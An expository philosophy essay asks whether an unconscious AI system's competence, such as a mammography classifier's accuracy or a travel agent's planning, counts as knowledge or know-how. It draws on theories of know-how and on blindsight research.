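# Whether competence without consciousness counts as knowledge

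## The question and the terms it turns on

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, who has it and how they get it. Its examples have nearly always been conscious people. Computer systems now reach correct answers in fields that take people years to master, and many people assume the systems experience nothing in doing so. Whether this competence is knowledge depends partly on facts about the systems and partly on what knowledge requires, which philosophers were disputing long before such systems existed.

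Take a system that reads mammograms, the X-rays that doctors use to screen women for breast cancer. It marks each suspicious region and gives it a score from 0 to 100. The developer recommends recalling the woman for further tests if a mark scores 10 or more. The system is more accurate than most radiologists. Suppose also that it experiences nothing, so there is nothing it is like for the system to find a tumour.

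Apart from that last supposition, the description is close to fact. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial system with 1,258 trained readers from the UK screening programme on 600 cases that were not in the software's training data. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a reader scores a randomly chosen breast with cancer above a randomly chosen breast without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The software reached 0.942 and the human readers averaged 0.878. At the developer's threshold, the software and the readers found about the same share of cancers (88.7% and 87.5%), but the software raised fewer false alarms, correctly clearing 87.4% of the breasts without cancer compared with 79.2% for the average reader.

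These test sets were hard and contained far more cancers than routine screening finds. The software's vendor funded the research but had no part in producing it. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence versus 101 radiologists* reports that a different product had a higher AUC than 62 of the 101, but that the best radiologists outperformed it in every dataset. According to the European recommendations in *ESR Essentials*, AI does better than people in reader studies and about as well as them when compared with past readings of consecutive screening cases. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* and found an average AUC of 0.890, but their prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.731 to 0.960. They support AI as a second reader, not as a replacement for the radiologist. So "more accurate than most radiologists"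 fairly describes some systems on some images, and that limited claim is enough for the philosophical question.

### Competence, knowledge and know-how

Practical epistemic competence is a reliable capacity to reach correct answers or sound recommendations in a field, and so to guide action. This definition sets no condition on the inner workings of the person or system that has the capacity. Accuracy figures alone are evidence only of competence in this sense.

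Knowledge of facts requires more. On the traditional analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), someone knows that something is the case if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. A man who is confident for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. A radiologist who correctly believes, based on the image, that there is a tumour in the left breast meets all three conditions.

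Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) describes a man named Smith who has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, yet it hardly seems to be knowledge, and philosophers have never agreed on what is missing.

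A similar case arises in breast screening when a reader flags the breast that has cancer but marks the wrong spot. When Taib and colleagues counted a cancer as found only if the mark fell on the tumour, the software's AUC dropped to 0.929 and the human average to 0.851. Both the software and the human readers apparently reached some right verdicts on wrong grounds, the humans more often.

Some philosophers dispute even that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford imagined Albert, who thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets most of the answers right, including the year Queen Elizabeth died. Radford held that Albert knows the date, since he must once have learned it, but does not believe it. Others reply that Albert tacitly believes it, or that he does not know it. If Radford is right, a lack of belief would not by itself prevent the mammogram system from having knowledge.

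Know-how is knowledge of how to do something, such as swim or read a scan. Gilbert Ryle made the contrast between knowing how and knowing that famous in 1949, and philosophers still dispute how know-how relates to ability and to knowledge of facts. For machines, it is useful to have a more cautious term, structural know-how. This is a learned internal organisation that produces correct performance, described without assuming awareness, belief or meaning. Despite its name, it may turn out not to be knowledge. The closest concept in the literature is the tacit knowledge discussed in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), which draws on debates of the 1980s and 1990s over whether neural networks could have knowledge even though they contain no explicit rules.

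### Consciousness and aboutness

A state is phenomenally conscious, or an experience, when there is something it is like to be in it, such as tasting coffee or seeing a white patch on a dark scan. A state is access-conscious when its information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not anyone experiences it. The mammogram system has a very limited form of access, because its score appears on a screen and drives the recommendation, but the software can't use the score for anything else. In the argument below, "not conscious" means that the system lacks phenomenal consciousness.

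In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined creature that behaves and functions as we do but has no experience. Declan Smithies, in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, asks readers to imagine waking up as one. You make breakfast and get through the working day as usual, but you experience none of it. Philosophers dispute whether zombies are possible, but Smithies sets that aside and asks what else we would lose if we lost experience. He describes one view on which a zombie could still represent the world, reason about it and know things, but he holds that it could neither know nor believe anything about the world.

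The zombie is in one respect a better test than the mammogram system, because it is like us except that it lacks experience and whatever depends on it. The software also lacks a body, any use for its answers, and every skill but one, so someone who feels sure that it knows nothing may be right for reasons that have little to do with consciousness.

Intentionality is a technical term for the property of being about something, and has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A road sign is about the bend ahead only because people put it up and read it that way. Its intentionality is derived, meaning that it comes from an interpreter or designer, whereas original intentionality does not. Kriegel points out in *Phenomenal Grounds of Epistemic Value* that many philosophers think language gets its content from thought, which would make even this sentence's intentionality derived. In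 one example from the UK test sets, the software scored an invasive cancer at 83 in one view and 90 in the other. Is the 90 about the cancer no matter who looks at it, or only for the radiologist who reads it that way?

### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case becomes an argument:

1. The system reliably reaches correct results in a field.
2. A learned, flexible capacity of this kind is know-how.
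3. Know-how is knowledge.
4. The system is not conscious.

So there is knowledge without consciousness.

The argument is valid: if the premises are all true, the conclusion cannot be false. Premise 1 has to credit the system with a capacity that is learned and flexible as well as reliable, or premise 2 will not apply to it. Granted that, premises 1 and 2 together give the system know-how, premise 3 makes its know-how knowledge, and premise 4 adds that the system is not conscious, so at least one thing has knowledge and no consciousness. In symbols, let *s* be the system, and let C stand for having such a capacity, H for having know-how, K for having knowledge and P for being phenomenally conscious:

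C(s), ∀x(C(x) → H(x)), ∀x(H(x) → K(x)), ¬P(s) ⊢ ∃x(K(x) ∧ ¬P(x))

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise. They might also object that "know-how" changes its meaning between premises, which is a real danger, since the argument would then prove nothing. If the term means structural know-how, premise 2 is true almost by definition, but premise 3 becomes the bold claim that a suitably organised network is already a case of knowledge. If it means what the radiologist has, premise 3 is easier to accept (though Kriegel doubts that knowing how is an epistemic matter at all), but premise 2 needs a defence.

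The main objections to premises 2 and 3 fit in a line each:

- No intentional action: know-how shows itself in what someone does on purpose, and the software does nothing on purpose.
- No justification: knowledge requires justified belief, and without experience nothing could justify one.
- No meaning: the scores are about cancer only for the people who read them, so the software has nothing of its own to know.

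The first objection is to premise 2, and the other two are mainly to premise 3. They do not all depend on consciousness in the same way. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that a system could in principle have intentional agency without experiencing anything. If so, the first objection may hold for a program that scores X-rays but fail for another machine that is no more conscious.

### Why premise 4 is an assumption

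No instrument detects experience, and performance can't show whether a system has it, since a zombie would perform exactly as we do. A theory of consciousness might settle the matter, but theories disagree about whether consciousness depends on the computation a system carries out, its physical causal structure, or a living body and its interactions with its surroundings. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies outright that language models, the systems behind chatbots, have phenomenal consciousness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) obtained illustrative probabilities from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 by varying the assumptions in a single model. They warn against treating that spread as an empirical range.

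That dispute is about language models. The optimist has much less reason to think that a program that only scores X-rays is conscious, which makes the program a good example. Its lack of consciousness is still an assumption, because a panpsychist, who thinks consciousness is present throughout nature, would say the program has some degree of it.

If premise 4 is false, the argument loses its example, but premises 1 to 3 are unaffected. The conclusion is conditional in any case. If the system is not conscious and its competence is knowledge, then knowledge does not require consciousness. Conversely, someone who is certain both that knowledge requires consciousness and that the system knows things must conclude that the system is conscious.

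### Three questions in one

People who ask whether a machine "really knows" medicine are often asking three things at once: whether it is competent, whether it knows, and whether it understands.

Testing can answer the first question, within limits. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, Google's mammography system detected 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. When the team then tried it at 12 working sites, the cases differed enough from the earlier ones that its threshold needed resetting. Competence is always relative to a range of cases. For many purposes, people care only about competence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, dismissing film plots about machines that wake up and hate us, wrote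 that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters", a remark that Anneborg (2020) quotes in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge* when asking whether machines can know. Russell is right about what a machine can do to us, but his point does not settle whether the machine knows anything, or whether a doctor should trust its output over her own judgement, which is a question of epistemic authority.

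Whether a machine knows something may have more than one answer, because "know" may have more than one sense. Some philosophers recognise a lightweight sense that requires only true belief. A teacher who wants to find out how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, for example, counts the right answers and does not ask for reasons. Ernest Sosa distinguishes two grades of a more demanding kind of knowledge. Animal knowledge needs only a belief that is true because the believer is competent. To know something "full well", the believer must also judge competently whether that competence can be trusted on this occasion. Anneborg allows that machines can have animal knowledge but denies that they can know "full well", arguing that reflection seems to need consciousness. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) places a similar limit on results that pass only among machines, but explicitly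 does not rule out that a machine could make the second-order judgement. This second position is safer, because a program that checked whether a new scanner's images fell outside its range would be monitoring its own reliability, and a further argument would be needed to show that it had to experience anything to do so.

Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, and philosophers disagree about whether grasping is an ability or an experience. *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which is embodied and experiential, and denies that language models have the second kind. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) makes the stronger claim that competence and comprehension are both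 possible without any awareness of experience. The mammogram system does poorly even on the functional test because it can use what it has learned for only one task, so it may be highly competent yet understand almost nothing about breast cancer.

Even if we keep the questions separate, their answers may depend on each other. In *Know-how as Competence*, Löwenstein defines know-how as the ability to do well in an activity, guided by an understanding of what it takes to do so. On that definition, the mammogram system could fail premise 2 for lack of understanding, however many tumours it found.

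## Knowing how to do something

Philosophers have placed several conditions on know-how, including Löwenstein's requirement of understanding. A stricter condition makes it easier to accept premise 3, that know-how is knowledge, but harder to accept premise 2, that a learned, flexible capacity is know-how.

The first example is the mammogram system, which is an image classifier, a program that assigns a label or score to a picture. The second is a goal-directed AI agent, a program that takes a goal, chooses steps towards it, checks the results and tries something else when a step fails. If a user wants to be in Vienna by Friday and the flights are full, the agent looks up trains. Suppose that neither machine is conscious.

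### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the "intellectualist legend", the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting some truth about how to act. He objected that consulting a truth is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required first consulting another truth, nobody could ever begin.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the argument from three premises, where a proposition is a claim that can be true or false:

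- Intellectualism: knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
- The action premise: whoever performs an action uses their knowledge of how to perform it.
- The contemplation premise: to use one's knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate it.

Suppose a woman bakes a loaf of bread. The action premise implies that she uses her knowledge of how to bake. Intellectualism implies that this means using her knowledge of a proposition, perhaps that dough rises in a warm place. The contemplation premise implies that she must contemplate that proposition. But contemplating is also an action, so she must use her knowledge of how to do that, which is knowledge of a second proposition that she must also contemplate, and so on. She would have to contemplate infinitely many propositions before she could bake the loaf. People do bake bread, so at least one premise is false, and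 Ryle concluded that it was intellectualism.

Carl Ginet (1975) rejected the contemplation premise instead. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, which shows that they know the door opens that way. They usually do this automatically, without putting any proposition into words, even silently. So people can use knowledge without contemplating it, and the regress does not start.

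Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001) added that the action premise holds only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. If a driver can brake at a red light without intentionally contemplating the fact that it is red, the regress stops there. Alva Noë replied that the contemplation might be intentional but unconscious. It is hard to see, though, why this would be true every time someone uses what they know.

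Later versions of the regress do not rely on contemplation. In one version, using knowledge of a fact always requires knowing how to use that fact. Intellectualists answer that using know-how would then require further know-how, so Ryle would face the same regress. Brian Weatherson (2017) starts from performances that are intelligent but not intentional, such as remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car. If bringing the right fact to mind at the right moment is intelligent, and everything intelligent draws on know-how, the regress returns. The intellectualist can reply that a well-timed check is evidence of know-how, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age, but that know-how need not guide it.

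Ryle also borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A student accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too and still can't see it. More premises won't help, because the student lacks the ability to draw the conclusion. Intellectualists may say that he never understood "if". Still, the puzzle fits computers well. A rule stored in a computer's memory does nothing until the processor operates on it, and the processor doesn't look up another rule to do so.

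Ryle and Ginet disagree about intellectualism, but both deny that conscious thought must come before intelligent action. So on either view, the mammogram system's lack of such thought is no reason to deny that it knows how to read a scan, which helps a defender of premise 2.

Doing something without consulting rules falls well short of showing know-how. Radiologists may read scans this way, but digestion doesn't involve consulting rules either, and nobody counts it as know-how. Ryle contrasted digestion, which merely happens in people, with thinking, which they do carefully or carelessly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney warns against replacing conscious rule-following with a hidden mechanism. If the mechanism is supposed to apply the right rule, we still have to explain what makes it apply the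 rule correctly.

### What Ryle asked for besides reliable output

Ryle separated skills from habits partly by how people acquire them. A pupil acquires a habit through drill, repeating a response until it becomes automatic. Training in a skill uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement, so that he learns to think about what he is doing. A skilled performer watches for mistakes, corrects them and adapts old lessons to new situations. Ryle's example was a cricket fielder, who has practised catching but can't have practised for the exact speed and height of the next ball. He contrasted skills with "mere competences" such as spelling and doing up buttons, which he thought left no room for improvement.

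The mammogram system meets part of this standard. The 600 cases in the UK study were new to it, much as each catch is new to the fielder. But when it misses a tumour, it does not detect the error or try again. Its corrections came during training, when an algorithm typically compares a network's outputs with known diagnoses and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. That is closer to drill than to the training of a pupil's judgement. The AI agent meets more of the standard. When it finds the flights full and tries trains instead, it detects a failure and responds to it, and Ryle did not require a hidden mental act behind such behaviour. He would want to see the same care across many kinds of difficulty, including ones its designers had not foreseen.

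Philosophers differ on how strict Ryle was about drill. In *Skill*, Carlotta Pavese (2026) reads him as excluding mere habits from know-how. Tanney is more permissive. Her puppy learned to sit on command within days, through drill, reward and correction, and she expects the puppy to know how to behave in Ryle's technical sense. If a drilled puppy can have know-how, the fact that a classifier's training resembled drill doesn't by itself rule out know-how in the classifier.

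However, her reading gives little support to the idea that knowledge is located inside the network. She argues that in ordinary talk, "Rasteau knows how to sit when told" and "Rasteau knows that he should sit when told" mean the same thing, and that neither phrase names an inner state. On that view, structural know-how might explain a performance without being what "know-how" refers to.

### Intellectualism and the swimmer

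Ryle's view prevailed for decades, and psychologists took up his distinction, for instance to describe patients with amnesia who could still acquire skills. Stanley and Williamson revived intellectualism with an argument from grammar. "Hannah knows where to buy a bicycle" means roughly that Hannah knows, of some place, that she can buy one there. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" appears to have the same structure, so it should mean that she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. In general:

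A person knows how to do something if and only if there is some way of doing it that they know is a way for them to do it.

Critics point to other languages. In French, Marie "sait nager", literally "knows to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a separate verb for such knowledge. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, answers that these languages also have a "how" construction, which may have two readings, only one of them equivalent to the form without "how". But she thinks the best case for intellectualism is not linguistic. Brandt (2025), in *Ryle vs. intellectualism*, complains that Stanley and Williamson never clearly explain what know-how is, which leaves the contrast with Ryle less sharp than people usually assume.

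In the best-known counterexample, a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows, of a way of swimming, that it is a way for him to swim, but he might still drown if someone threw him into the pool.

Stanley and Williamson reply that the beginner knows the right proposition under the wrong mode of presentation, or way of thinking about it. John may see a man in a mirror and believe that the man's trousers are on fire without realising that he is the man. Similarly, the beginner thinks of the stroke as something he is watching, whereas a swimmer thinks of it under a practical mode of presentation.

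Glick's *Practical modes of presentation* gives good reasons to reject the idea that a swimmer's way of thinking about a stroke is practical because she thinks of it through what it feels like to perform. If that idea were right, experience would be part of know-how, and unconscious machines could not know how to do anything. Glick objects that nobody could then know how to do something that has no characteristic feel. It would also mean that Joe, who learned to wiggle his ears years ago and has forgotten how it felt, no longer knows how to do it, when he may only need to try. Glick also rules out proprioception, the sense of one's own body's position, as what makes a way of thinking practical, because people know how to do calculations, which involve no movement, and some people without proprioceptive feedback have learned to perform bodily actions.

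Glick's main objection is that intellectualists may have the order of explanation backwards. A carpenter who knows how to use a hammer can think "this is how to hammer" in a way that someone watching her perhaps can't. Intellectualists need that thought to be part of her know-how. But she may be able to think it only because she already knows how to hammer, and Glick finds no argument that rules this out. If he is right, know-how comes first and the thought may never follow, so a machine could have the know-how without the thought. His argument does not show that any machine does.

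Intellectualists have tried to do without practical modes. Stanley suggested that the beginner knows only how he *could* swim after some lessons, and that real know-how means knowing how one can swim in one's present physical state. Glick tested this reply with an imagined swimmer, Mary, who is physically able to swim but has forgotten how she does it. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still sink. So intellectualists seem to need a practical way of knowing, and they have to explain what it is.

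### Practical senses and computer programs

Pavese's 2015 answer uses an idea from Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" pick out the same planet in different ways, which Frege called senses. A practical sense, which Pavese models on a computer program, picks out a task by breaking it down into operations that a particular system can already carry out and ways of combining them.

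A machine that can add and repeat but has no operation for multiplying can still be programmed to work out 4 × 3, by starting at zero and adding 4 three times. The additions are the machine's primitive operations, and the repetition combines them. A machine that represents multiplication this way can multiply because it can perform every step. By analogy, the swimmer's representation breaks the stroke down into movements she can make, whereas the beginner at the poolside has seen the same stroke but has no such breakdown of it.

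This makes it much easier for intellectualists to say that machines know how to do things. On this account, the practical element resembles something computers do routinely, although it had seemed to need a human body or human experience, and consciousness is not part of the account. Some intellectualists also count the representations that control bodily movement as practical, even if they involve no concepts. In *Intellectualisms* (2026), Pavese extends her intellectualism "in a qualified way" to intelligence below the level of the whole agent.

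But a practical sense is only a way of representing a task. Intellectualists also require knowledge of the proposition that this is a way for me to do it. The multiplication program contains the steps but not the claim that they are a way to multiply, and it would run the same way even if its programmer had misunderstood its purpose.

An example from Pavese shows why the missing claim might matter. Miriam, who was born blind and is brilliant with numbers, has never heard of chess. She learns a set of algebraic rules that happen to translate the rules of chess. When she gains her sight and finds a chessboard, she sees two ways to apply her rules to the pieces. One gives chess, and the other gives a game in which the king and queen swap roles. She can follow the rules perfectly either way. Pavese argues that Miriam still can't play chess intentionally, and so doesn't know how to play it, until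 she learns which way is chess.

The mammogram system is at best in Miriam's position. It turns an array of pixel values into a score, and the radiologist takes the score to be about cancer. Miriam needs only one more piece of information, but it is unclear whether the software could take in such information. The program analogy also fits a trained network less closely than a program someone wrote by hand. The classifier's primitive operations are mostly multiplications and additions, and a network that identifies birds uses the same ones. An AI agent that writes out a plan comes closer to the model. It has a list of subtasks it can carry out, and may even produce the sentence "This will get the traveller to Vienna by Friday." The intellectualist then has to ask whether the sentence expresses something the agent believes.

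Intellectualism therefore excludes systems that know no relevant proposition, whether or not they have experience. *Can AI Know?* (2024) argues that knowledge of a proposition, as philosophers have traditionally analysed it, does not require experience, so anyone who accepts that analysis must take seriously the possibility that AI systems and zombies know things. If so, intellectualists have no objection to premise 3, because they take know-how to be knowledge of a fact. But premise 2 is doubtful on their view, because a system can have a learned capacity without belief.

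### Skill as the ability to act intentionally

In her 2026 account, Pavese counts only agents' capacities to act as abilities. The Earth and a dancer both have the capacity to spin, but only the dancer is an agent. A skill is an acquired ability to do something intentionally. Pavese holds that having the skill to do something is the same as knowing how to do it, although a person's know-how must be good enough for them to count as *skilled*. Her conditions on skill are therefore also conditions on know-how, and they bear directly on premise 2.

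Pavese uses the case of Susie to argue that reliable success is not enough. Susie likes to annoy John and believes that her smoking annoys him, but he is actually annoyed at seeing her with something on her lips. Whenever she tries to annoy him, she lights a cigarette, so she succeeds every time. Pavese says that Susie has the ability to annoy John but does so neither intentionally nor skilfully.

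Many people will feel that Susie does annoy John on purpose, since she wants to, tries to and succeeds. Pavese's contrary verdict seems to rest on the assumption that an intentional action must succeed in roughly the way the agent supposes. Even readers who reject the verdict can see that Susie differs from someone who understands what irritates John. If he stopped minding about her lips and began to object to the smell of smoke, Susie would carry on as before without knowing that anything had changed.

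A classifier that flags the correct breast but marks the wrong spot is in a similar position, because it reaches the right verdict from the wrong feature. It also lacks an aim, which Susie has, and improving its accuracy would not give it one.

Pavese's treatment of subsystems also counts against the classifier. She distinguishes the level at which we explain what someone does by their goals, beliefs and intentions from the lower levels at which scientists describe information processing and neurons. The capacity to process visual input belongs to a lower level, so it is not a skill. Radiologists' training gives them habits of attention that they can't always control, so a radiologist may find herself looking at parts of an X-ray she no longer wants to look at. Pavese classes these as habits that enter into skills. She allows that people might build perceptual skills, such as bird-watching,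 on their natural capacities. Pavese does not discuss AI systems in the chapter, but it follows fairly directly from her account that a program that reproduces only what a radiologist's trained eye does has reproduced a component of the radiologist's skill.

The component lacks control. Pavese distinguishes guidance, which is adjusting one's movements while the goal stays fixed, from agentive control, which also includes adjusting when the goal changes. Someone with agentive control can hold back or stop, and an expert can even make mistakes deliberately. For example, a chess player who wants to lose can see that castling is best and play something else. Some people with ideomotor apraxia, a disorder that often follows a stroke, can't make the sign of the cross when asked but may make it easily on entering a church, so they have kept the habit but lost the skill. A scan triggers the classifier's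 score much as entering the church triggers their gesture. A chess program with adjustable strength can play badly, but the user decides that it should.

The AI agent is a harder case. Pavese describes an experiment in which volunteers learned to press buttons for two kinds of snack, after which one snack lost its appeal. People who then pressed less for that snack were acting on their current goals, while those who carried on were acting out of habit. A similar test would be easy to run on the travel agent. If the user said that Friday no longer mattered, a well-designed agent would stop looking for expensive last-minute seats. Pavese also argues that reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, is active because the learner selects among actions, and calls the opposite view a philosophers' myth. So being trained by rewards need not count against an AI agent.

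A sceptic will answer that the goal belongs to the user and the agent merely processes it. But employees intentionally pursue other people's goals, so the sceptic has to show that the program never makes the goal its own in the way an employee does. *Can AI systems have free will?* argues that a system could have intentional agency without experience. Pavese's conditions do not mention experience either, and she doubts that a basketball player's automatic catch is any less intentional because it is made without conscious reflection. In *Skill in Action* (2026), she holds that intentional action is by nature the employment of skills. On her view, then, a program that acted intentionally would have skills, whether or not it was conscious.

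The intentional-action condition is less neutral than it looks, because intentional action may require belief. On many influential views, doing something intentionally requires a belief about how to do it. Kieran Setiya objects that a man recovering from an injury can clench his fist intentionally without believing that he will succeed. Pavese replies that the man must at least think he has some chance of succeeding. If she is right, the condition brings back much of what intellectualists required. She also reports that all sides agree that know-how requires the ability to act intentionally, but Glick lists the claim that know-how doesn't require ability as a main tenet of intellectualism, so the agreement can't be complete.

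Pavese says she is sharpening the word "skill" to pick out one natural kind, and that a wider notion may be useful for other purposes, as the notion of metal is useful alongside that of gold. A defender of premise 2 could therefore accept everything she says about skill and still call the classifier's capacity structural know-how, but could not then use her account to show that this capacity is knowledge.

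### Whose know-how is it?

Most hospitals that use such software pair it with a radiologist, so premise 2 may credit the know-how to the wrong party. Gloria Andrada and J. Adam Carter (2025) examine what technology means for anti-intellectualism, which they take to be the view that people know how to do something in virtue of being able to do it intentionally. According to *Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities* (2025), they list general questions about an ability and its related technology, covering what the ability is, what norms apply to it and how it relates to knowledge.

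Suppose a radiologist uses the software to find small tumours that she would otherwise miss. She intends to find cancer, and she finds it. On one view, she now knows how to find those tumours, just as someone who needs glasses knows how to read. The software would then support her know-how without having any. On another view, she only knows how to use a device that finds them. An anti-intellectualist needs some way to decide between these views, and measuring how accurate she and the software are together won't settle it.

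Carter has elsewhere proposed a stricter anti-intellectualism, on which know-how requires an intellectual grasp of the method as well as a reliable ability. This would exclude the classifier, and perhaps also the radiologist if she has no idea why the software marks what it does. Robertson (2024), in *A Problem for Autonomous Know-How*, argues that Carter has not dealt with the worry that this requirement excludes less sophisticated agents. *Skills and savoir-faire* objects that Carter's view concedes too much to intellectualism and inherits its problems. Both objections suggest that an anti-intellectualist who requires a grasp of the method in order to exclude machines will struggle to avoid excluding some creatures that seem to know how to do things.

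Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, distinguish "efficient task-completion" from a broader kind of intelligence, "intelligent engagement in activity". In chess and Go, the rules fix the possible moves and what counts as winning. Human action has no such limits. It calls for common sense, which they tie to practical wisdom, or good judgement about how to act and live well. A program could outscore radiologists at finding tumours and still be unable to judge whether investigating a slow-growing one would do an elderly patient any good. Adding more separate abilities would not give it that kind of judgement.

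They explicitly set aside differences in computational processes and physical material, so they do not exclude a machine merely for being built differently from us. But they draw their picture of practical intelligence from the first-person experience of acting, and someone might suspect that practical intelligence, as they describe it, partly depends on having that experience. In any case, their target is human-level practical intelligence, which is much more than knowing how to do one thing, since a boy can know how to play chess without any wisdom about how to live.

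### Whether know-how is an epistemic matter

Even if the classifier has know-how, premise 3 may fail because know-how may not be a kind of knowledge. When Kriegel considers which kinds of knowledge would survive in a world of zombies, he sets know-how aside, remarking that it may not be an epistemic phenomenon at all. He says this depends on what "epistemic" means, but does not argue the point. If it is not, the word "know" in "know how to swim" is misleading, and a swimmer's ability is the same kind of thing as her strength or balance. The argument would then fail for her as well as for the software.

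Ryle's own observations give the doubt some support. People can partly know how to do something and gradually get better at it, but nobody partly knows that Vienna is in Austria. Abilities also aren't true or false, and it is odd to ask what justifies them. Intellectualists reply that someone who half knows how to swim knows part of the answer to how to swim. If know-how consists in such answers, it is knowledge in the full sense. The doubt is therefore most serious for anti-intellectualists, who found it easiest to attribute know-how to the classifier.

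One possible test comes from Aristotle, who counted a craft as knowledge because it can be taught. Pavese points out that he thought craftsmen could teach what they knew, while people with only experience could not. She does not make teachability a condition of skill, although she thinks people can generally learn one another's skills. Engineers can copy a trained network onto another machine, but this transfers the mechanism behind an ability without teaching it. An AI agent that explained to a novice how to plan a difficult journey, and corrected his attempts, would meet Aristotle's test far better.

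Most of these theories were not written with AI systems in mind, so the verdicts below mainly come from applying their conditions to two machines assumed not to be conscious.

| Theory | Condition | Image classifier | Goal-directed AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryle's anti-intellectualism | Flexible performance, with attention to mistakes and their correction | Probably not: it handles new scans but does not correct itself | Possibly, if it corrects itself across many new situations |
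| Stanley and Williamson's intellectualism | Knowing, under a practical mode of presentation, that *w* is a way to do the task oneself | No, unless it knows such a proposition | Only if its plans express knowledge |
| Intellectualism with practical senses | The same knowledge, with the task broken down into operations the system can perform | Meets the practical part at best | Meets the practical part more clearly; the knowledge remains in doubt |
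| Pavese on skill | An acquired ability to act intentionally, under the agent's control | No: it is not an agent | Yes, if it has goals and acts on them intentionally |
| Carter's stricter anti-intellectualism | A reliable ability and an intellectual grasp of the method | No | Only if it grasps why its method works |
| Hasselberger and Lott on practical intelligence | Intelligent engagement in activity, with good judgement about how to act and live | No | Not through completing tasks alone |
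| Kriegel's doubt | None: know-how may not be epistemic | Any know-how it has may not be knowledge | The same |

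## Competence without awareness in people and animals

Few theories of know-how require experience, but competence might still depend on it in practice. The people whose know-how nobody doubts are all conscious. If their performance collapsed whenever awareness failed, a competent machine without experience would seem much stranger. Neurologists have studied patients who seem to perform tasks without awareness, though researchers still argue about what those patients experience.

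### Blindsight

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that receives most signals from the eyes, respond correctly to things they say they can't see. Psychologists call this blindsight. GY, the patient they have studied most, lost almost all of that area on the left side after a traffic accident when he was eight. The left side serves the right half of the visual field. GY says he lost all his vision there, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp posts.

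Because such patients deny seeing anything, experimenters make them guess. In 1997 Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black circle in GY's blind field during one of two short intervals and asked him which. Phillips reports in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that when GY knew where to expect the circle, he was right 98% of the time at one location and 97% at another. He reported being aware of it on only 65% and 62% of trials. Even if he made all his mistakes on trials when he reported no awareness, he was right on more than 90% of those trials.

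At the age of 52, the patient TN had two strokes, 36 days apart, that destroyed his primary visual cortex on both sides. In a test described in *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*, he reported none of the small white circles that appeared at 64 positions in front of him. He walks with a stick and, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception*, needs someone to guide him. For *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*, De Gelder and colleagues (2008) filmed him walking without help down a long corridor, where he turned and stepped around the barriers they had placed. A teaching page from Hanover College reports that the researchers had told him the corridor was empty, and that afterwards he did not know what he had avoided.

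GY answers only when an experimenter makes him choose, whereas nobody asked TN to guess where the barriers were. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, therefore considers TN's walk more interesting behaviour than correct guessing. But TN is only one patient, and similar cases are rare. CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly* notes that he might have used echoes to locate the barriers, although the silence during the experiment makes this very unlikely.

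### Whether these patients see after all

Phillips accepts that GY performs well but denies that GY does so without awareness. He thinks GY sees consciously but very badly, and says "no" because he needs a strong signal before he will say he saw something.

The idea comes from signal detection theory, which explains a yes-or-no answer by two quantities. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how far signals from a real target differ on average from background noise. The criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant the person is to say yes, with 0 meaning no bias either way. In the simplest version, where signals and noise vary equally and follow the normal bell curve:

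P(says yes when there is a target) = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

P(chooses the right interval out of two) = Φ(*d′*/√2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Azzopardi and Cowey put GY's criterion at about 2 when he answered yes or no and about 0 when he chose between intervals. If his sensitivity was also 2, he would say yes to only 16% of targets but choose the right interval 92% of the time, because choosing only requires picking the stronger of two signals. A single weak, conscious signal could therefore produce both the denials and the good guesses.

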